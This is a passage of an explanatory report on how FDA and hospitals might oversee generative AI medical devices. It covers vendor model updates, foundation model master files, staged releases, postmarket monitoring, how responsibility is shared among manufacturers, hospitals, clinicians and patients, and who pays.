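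This advice would help FDA decide whether to authorize a device, but it does not cover what should happen when the vendor replaces the model, and a full description of the old model gives little information about the new one. FDA had come closer to addressing this problem in its 2024 background document by suggesting that manufacturers might need to monitor the foundation model as well as the device built on it.

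The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lists three sources of change from FDA's 2026 discussion paper: the manufacturer's own updates and retraining, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by an outside model developer. FDA is considering an approach in which the manufacturer might only need to document some changes in its quality system but might need FDA's authorization before making others. PCCPs are one option in between.

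The agency also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to vendors' updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Its main idea for assessing a change is for the manufacturer to retest the capabilities evaluated before authorization and compare the results with that baseline. According to Hall Render, this could apply to a new model or to changes in the device's prompts, safety filters, or document retrieval. Manufacturers usually control the last three, so pinning the model does not by itself keep the device the same.

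FDA proposes foundation model device master files to address the lack of information. A model developer could voluntarily file confidential information about its model with FDA, and a device manufacturer could refer to that file in its own submission with the developer's permission. FDA reviewers could read the file without the manufacturer seeing it. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, and its results on healthcare tests and for different groups of patients. It might also contain commitments about updates.

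Such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective. The vendor could still change the model, and unless it committed to keeping the file current, FDA could be left with a description of a model no longer in use. The manufacturer also might learn little from the file, because it cannot read it.

Vendors may choose not to take part. According to Innolitics, FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a vendor win customers who need FDA clearance. That seems plausible for a company that specializes in medical models, but for a large general-purpose vendor, medical devices may be too small a market to justify promises about updates.

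### Releasing a device in stages

The manufacturer can also limit how many patients a bad version reaches. At the 2024 meeting, Steven Posnack, a health technology official at the Department of Health and Human Services, proposed a "prescale" phase between FDA review and nationwide release. He noted that an implant is available across the country once FDA approves it, whereas a company can release software gradually. He said Google, for example, kept Gmail in beta for five years.

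Dreyer replied that his hospitals already do something similar, testing a product for 90 days to six months without letting it affect patients' care. But they do this after FDA has authorized the product, and the results apply to their own sites. Posnack asked whether some of that testing could become part of the regulatory process. In response, the committee discussed an interim deployment phase before large-scale use.

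A limited release is good at exposing common failures, such as a device that cannot cope with a hospital's scanners. It is less useful for rare ones. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 reports, and five hospitals try it on 100 reports a day each. They would need 60 days, or 30,000 reports, for a 95% chance of encountering the error even once:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

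Someone would then have to recognize it. If the vendor replaced the model on day 50, the count would have to restart. But a manufacturer could use the same approach for each new version and release it to a few hospitals first.

Innolitics partner Yujan Shrestha suggested using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to release devices in stages. A company whose device was not yet ready for nationwide use could get clearance sooner, sell it on a limited scale and collect more data. Its PCCP would state the results it had to achieve, and once it achieved them, it could expand nationwide without going back to FDA. Shrestha compared this to the software engineering practice of writing tests before code, except that FDA would approve the tests.

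The proposal would extend PCCPs beyond what Paulsen described. PCCPs cover changes to a device that would otherwise need a new submission, and selling an unchanged device to more hospitals does not normally need one. FDA would first have to restrict the original authorization to certain sites or a certain number of patients, and it would still have to find the device safe and effective for those early patients.

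Shrestha stands to gain commercially if FDA adopts his approach. Innolitics builds software for device companies and helps them obtain FDA clearance, and it advertises the kind of monitoring systems he recommends. He told the committee that the firm had paid for his trip. His account of how small companies behave does draw on experience with such clients.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

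Shrestha proposes a version of an exchange that FDA raised in its 2026 paper, accepting less certainty before authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. He argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch. A company has to pay for the study before earning any revenue, and the cost can bankrupt a small one. Monitoring continues after release and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Changes by vendors strengthen his case because they can make a premarket study outdated overnight.

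The trade works only if the monitoring happens. Shrestha himself told the committee in 2024 that companies' postmarket work was likely to "fall through the cracks" after their first clearance. He said they concentrate their limited money on getting to market and leave the rest for later. In 2026 he wrote that any serious manufacturer would monitor its product anyway. The earlier remark is more convincing because it explains why a company would neglect the work and goes against his commercial interest. But it is one consultant's impression, and he gave no figures on how often companies fail to complete promised studies.

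Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen argued against choosing between the two kinds of evidence. He told the committee that FDA should either presume generative devices to be high-risk or create a stricter review for those it places in a lower class. He also wanted robust monitoring, and thresholds for suspending companies that repeatedly break the rules.

Lenz points to earlier guidance on Premarket Approval and De Novo classification, under which FDA may authorize a device while questions about its effectiveness remain and resolve them with later data. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. Companies that plan on a lighter review for generative devices may therefore not get one.

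A staged release is the safer form of the trade, because a company that skips the promised monitoring cannot expand its sales. Once the device is available nationwide, the company loses that incentive to monitor, but the vendor can still replace the model. FDA could make monitoring a special control, as it did for the sepsis software, so that the duty lasts as long as the device is on sale. Lenz thinks some of the paper's other ideas for postmarket control may require new legal powers.

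## Who is responsible when a hospital deploys the tool

A special control would put the duty to monitor on the manufacturer, because manufacturers are the companies FDA regulates. At the 2024 meeting, committee member Apurv Soni, who directs a digital medicine program at UMass Chan Medical School, asked what responsibility the makers of electronic health records should have. Sonja Fulmer, deputy director of FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, replied that FDA wanted to learn how those makers, hospitals and clinicians might share responsibility. But according to FDA's transcript, she said that only device manufacturers were within the agency's purview and that its questions to the committee concerned controls on them.

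A manufacturer that builds on another company's model gives up control of that model but remains responsible for the whole device. In its 2024 background document, FDA warned that a change in the data behind a foundation model could bias the device or affect its intended use. FDA can therefore hold a manufacturer responsible for a fault it did not cause and could not have prevented. A contract may let the manufacturer recover its losses from the vendor, but it does not transfer the manufacturer's duty to FDA.

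Hospitals do have one duty under device law. FDA's reporting rules require them to report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a radiologist deletes an invented finding from an AI draft before signing the report, the hospital does not have to report the error to anyone.

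The people who are legally responsible when a device fails are often not the ones who can notice the failure. In the case of the false fractures at Keith Dreyer's hospital group, the manufacturer was responsible for the device, but only the hospital could have known that the scanner's slice thickness had changed. The radiologist who signed the report was responsible for the patient and had no reason to check the slice thickness.

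### What the committee left unassigned

The committee wanted information shared through a central system, implementation failures reported as well as device errors, and users taught about data drift. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), the committee also wanted performance data sent back to community hospitals. Soni had pointed out that hospitals often contribute data to shared projects without getting the findings.

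In its answers on monitoring, the committee asked manufacturers to track outcomes for each patient group and gave hospitals no explicit task. It did not settle whether the hospital or the manufacturer should compare local data with the training data, who should pay, or who must act if the comparison shows a problem. The idea of "shared responsibility" came from a speaker, Christopher Longhurst, and from Soni's exchange with Fulmer, but the committee did not adopt it in these answers.

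### The case for duties on hospitals

Longhurst, whose health system dropped its outdated X-ray tool, made three recommendations:

- FDA should reconsider the 510(k) route for AI and have more power to require transparent data on patient outcomes.
- It should have more authority over devices after they go on sale.
- Hospitals and health systems should face a regulatory requirement to test AI locally and monitor it, which would also give FDA evidence.

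He based his case for outcomes data partly on a review of research on AI and COVID-19. Researchers had published more than 9,000 articles in two years, and the reviewers found only four that measured clinical outcomes. One was his hospital's study of the X-ray tool.

FDA officials agreed that the agency's powers are limited. Troy Tazbaz, who then directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the committee that FDA's postmarket authority mostly depends on adverse events. He said FDA would need more proactive powers to catch a model before it failed. Fulmer noted that FDA can already set special controls and require studies of some higher-risk devices after approval.

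Dreyer supported placing duties on hospitals, even though his own hospital would have to meet them. He borrowed the idea of a "deployer" from the European Union's AI Act. In medicine, a deployer is the hospital, health system or practice that uses a device with its own patients. Under the Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and warn the provider of serious problems. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

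Dreyer conceded that a similar rule might take FDA into the practice of medicine, which it does not regulate. He answered that this software works on data, which the hospital controls. A manufacturer cannot keep a device accurate if a hospital keeps changing the scans the device receives.

Thomas Radman asked Dreyer whether FDA should recall a whole product that fails at one site. Dreyer thought the device could reasonably stay in use at the other 98 sites in his example if it worked there. That makes sense when the cause is specific to one hospital, but any hospital that chose the same slice thickness could get the same false fractures. Under FDA's rules, a recall can also be a correction, such as a change to the instructions, so the manufacturer could warn every hospital about the setting without removing the device from use.

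For that to happen, the first hospital has to report the problem. Dreyer said that when an AI product fails, his staff typically stop using it. When he had complained to FDA officials earlier, they pointed out that there had been no recalls. He thought there had been none because the products were not important enough to recall. If hospitals stop using failing software without reporting it, the absence of recalls is weak evidence that the software works. Requiring hospitals to report such failures would cost much less than requiring them to run a full monitoring program.

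### What small hospitals can afford

Dreyer's group spends an estimated $50,000 to test a product on its own data before adopting it. He considers this reasonable for software that costs $250,000 to $1 million to deploy. If all the group's hospitals use the product, the test costs about $3,300 per hospital. An independent hospital that ran the same test would pay the full amount.

Committee member Chevon Rariy, a physician and chief health officer of Oncology Care Partners, replied that few organizations have as many resources as Dreyer's. She worried that rules designed for large systems would shut out community clinics, and that developers would then collect even less data on the patients those clinics treat. Thomas Maddox raised a similar objection about rural hospitals, which lack the data and the staff. He predicted that a small rural hospital faced with strict reporting rules would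 say it could not comply, and that its patients would lose the tool.

Even with enough money, a hospital that produces ten reports a day would need 66 days to collect the 660 or so that clinicians must review to detect a modest rise in errors.

Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, argued that even an imperfect AI tool could help small hospitals decide which patients to transfer. Her father suffered severe burns in rural Kansas, and the local hospital kept him overnight although he met several criteria for transfer to a burn center. He died about a week later. But a small hospital might struggle to notice if the tool began to recommend keeping patients who should be transferred.

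Peter Elkin suggested taking the monitoring work away from hospitals. Many hospitals already send records to health information exchanges, which combine data from different providers, and he described a federal proposal to gather the data at the National Library of Medicine. Analysts could then look for failures without asking rural hospitals for anything more. Pooling the data would help most with failures shared by hospitals. If the cause is one hospital's scanner, analysts would still have to pick out the few cases it affected, and the records would have to show which device and version produced each result.

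Dreyer preferred accreditation, in which an outside body checks a facility against set standards. He said the American College of Radiology works with 40,000 facilities and charges a few thousand dollars per scanner. He added that Medicare will not pay for a CT or MRI scan without accreditation, which gives facilities a strong reason to comply. However, that rule covers suppliers such as doctors' offices and freestanding imaging centers, not hospitals, so the government would need a new rule for hospital AI. Checking a scanner is also simpler than judging paragraphs of text, and the fee for AI might be higher.

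In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance for hospitals on monitoring their AI tools, assessing them for bias and reporting safety events confidentially. The guidance was voluntary and not tied to payment. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, only 61% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 said they had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had done so for bias. Hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to have done these evaluations, which supports Rariy's concern.

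Yujan Shrestha wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, with each device sending them a random sample of de-identified cases. Ami Bhatt saw the appeal of monitoring that comes with the device, because many hospitals have no data scientists. A manufacturer could use one system for all its customers, but it would be evaluating its own product. Rariy suggested random outside audits, which would make biased evaluations easier to catch. Hospitals would still have to supply clinicians' corrections and patients' outcomes.

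Monitoring by the manufacturer, along with a registry that lets outsiders compare sites, is probably the most realistic option for small hospitals. The hospital could then be responsible only for keeping the monitoring switched on, telling the manufacturer about new scanners or settings, and reporting failures. Large hospital systems could continue their local testing.

### Three ways to use a model

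Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts chest X-ray reports and uses it as labeled. The manufacturer is responsible to FDA for the device, including the model inside it, and radiologists are responsible for the reports they sign. The drafts could get worse if the vendor replaces the model or the hospital buys a new X-ray machine. The manufacturer is better placed to notice the effect of a new model, and the hospital the effect of a new machine, but the hospital has no general duty to FDA to check whether the drafts have become worse.

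Suppose a hospital adds an instruction to the software's prompt to keep every report under 100 words, and the software starts leaving out small lung nodules. If the manufacturer offered a length setting, it should have tested short reports, and the omission is a fault in the device. If hospital staff bypassed the manufacturer's limits, they have created a version that nobody tested.

Under FDA's quality rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a remanufacturer, with obligations like those of a manufacturer. It is unclear how large a change to a prompt would count as significant. FDA warned in 2024 that site-specific versions of a device can complicate monitoring. If 200 hospitals each wrote their own prompt, the manufacturer would have 200 versions to monitor. The manufacturer could limit what hospitals may change and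 record every change.

Dreyer pointed out that general-purpose models make it much easier for hospitals to create software solely for their own use. If such a tool recommends treatments, it could be a medical device regardless of who built it. The hospital would then develop, deploy and monitor the tool itself, with no outside manufacturer looking for errors and no other customers to report them.

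The law is least settled on who is responsible when a hospital deploys the tool. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering with FDA when they make devices solely for use in their own practice. It is much less clear whether a health system with hundreds of physicians could rely on that exemption.

Local development can work well. Researchers at UC San Diego studied their own sepsis model, which was not generative, and Longhurst reported a 17% reduction in deaths across the health system's two emergency departments. The effect was larger in the department that serves a more disadvantaged population. But UC San Diego had researchers who could measure the result. Another hospital could write a prompt for a general-purpose model within days and have no way to tell whether it helps patients.

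### Clinicians as the last check

However a hospital obtains its tool, a clinician may be the last person able to stop an error. Dreyer trusted radiologists to stop errors because reading scans is their job and they are liable for the reports they sign. He compared AI to a self-driving bus, which he thought should still have a licensed driver on board. He was more worried about clinicians outside radiology who use AI results on scans they are not trained to interpret.

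Nina Kottler described how an expert and an AI tool can make up for each other's mistakes. Her practice studied software that looks for brain aneurysms on CT scans. The software improved radiologists' sensitivity (the share of real aneurysms they found) by 24%, and the radiologists would have improved the software's sensitivity by 34%. This benefit depends on having a clinician who can find aneurysms without help.

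Maddox gave a less encouraging example from cardiology, where electrocardiogram machines have printed automated interpretations for decades. He said a busy rural doctor who needs to know whether a patient is having a major heart attack will accept the printout and act on it. Pratik Shah said even specialists such as dermatologists may be unable to catch a model's mistakes on patients with darker skin, because they see few such patients during training.

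Kottler and Bhatt disagreed about what standard AI should meet in places without specialists. Kottler wanted to compare it with an expert's reading. Bhatt observed that many patients never get one, so a device that falls short of an expert could still improve their care. Her argument is a good reason to allow some imperfect devices in these places. Outside monitoring is also more important there, because no local expert will catch the errors.

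FDA can require labeling that tells clinicians to review a device's output, but it cannot ensure that a tired doctor does so carefully. Manufacturers should therefore test a device with the kind of clinician who will use it. A trial with radiologists would reveal little about how an emergency doctor would respond to the same device errors.

### Patients who find mistakes

Grace Cordovano, the patient advocate, told the committee about her unsuccessful attempt to check whether AI software had read her mammogram correctly. Her mammograms had shown no benign findings for 13 years, but her latest report listed several and mentioned that the center had used cancer detection software. She asked for the software's output and for a copy of the mammogram without the AI applied, but staff told her they didn't do that. A month later, she received a letter saying that she needed an MRI.

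Patients cannot report an AI error if they do not know that AI was involved. Cordovano wanted patients to have access to AI output as part of their medical records, and she also wanted a public resource showing where each authorized device is in use. She said that a patient who cannot get a copy of a record can go to the hospital's privacy officer, but that there is no equivalent for AI.

Radman's proposed error button would help only if people could find it, so he suggested that manufacturers test this before sale. He also proposed a board to decide which reports describe real errors. Elkin noted that patient safety organizations already collect reports about devices in a standard format, which FDA could build on. Patients are well placed to notice a diagnosis that nobody discussed or an operation recorded on the wrong knee, but are unlikely to notice that the software missed a nodule.

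### Who pays

Radman suggested funding monitoring in communities without research grants by raising the user fees that makers of generative devices pay to FDA. Diana Miller of the device company Medtronic, who represented industry on the committee, thought users, manufacturers, FDA and payers should share the burden. She warned that expensive monitoring could deter companies from making these devices, and wanted FDA to build on manufacturers' existing quality systems. Tazbaz said payment was probably outside the scope of the discussion.

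Frederick Chen of the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, wanted developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases. Longhurst and Dreyer, who both work for large health systems, accepted that hospitals should do some of the monitoring. Cordovano wanted patients to take part in oversight and did not think industry should control it alone.

There was still no agreement by 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes the advice as competing and widely varied.

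FDA could influence hospitals without new powers over them. Fulmer suggested that special controls and predetermined change control plans might encourage manufacturers to get the data they need by working more closely with hospitals. A manufacturer could go further and make data sharing a condition of sale. A large health system could negotiate those terms, but a rural hospital would probably have to accept them or go without the device.
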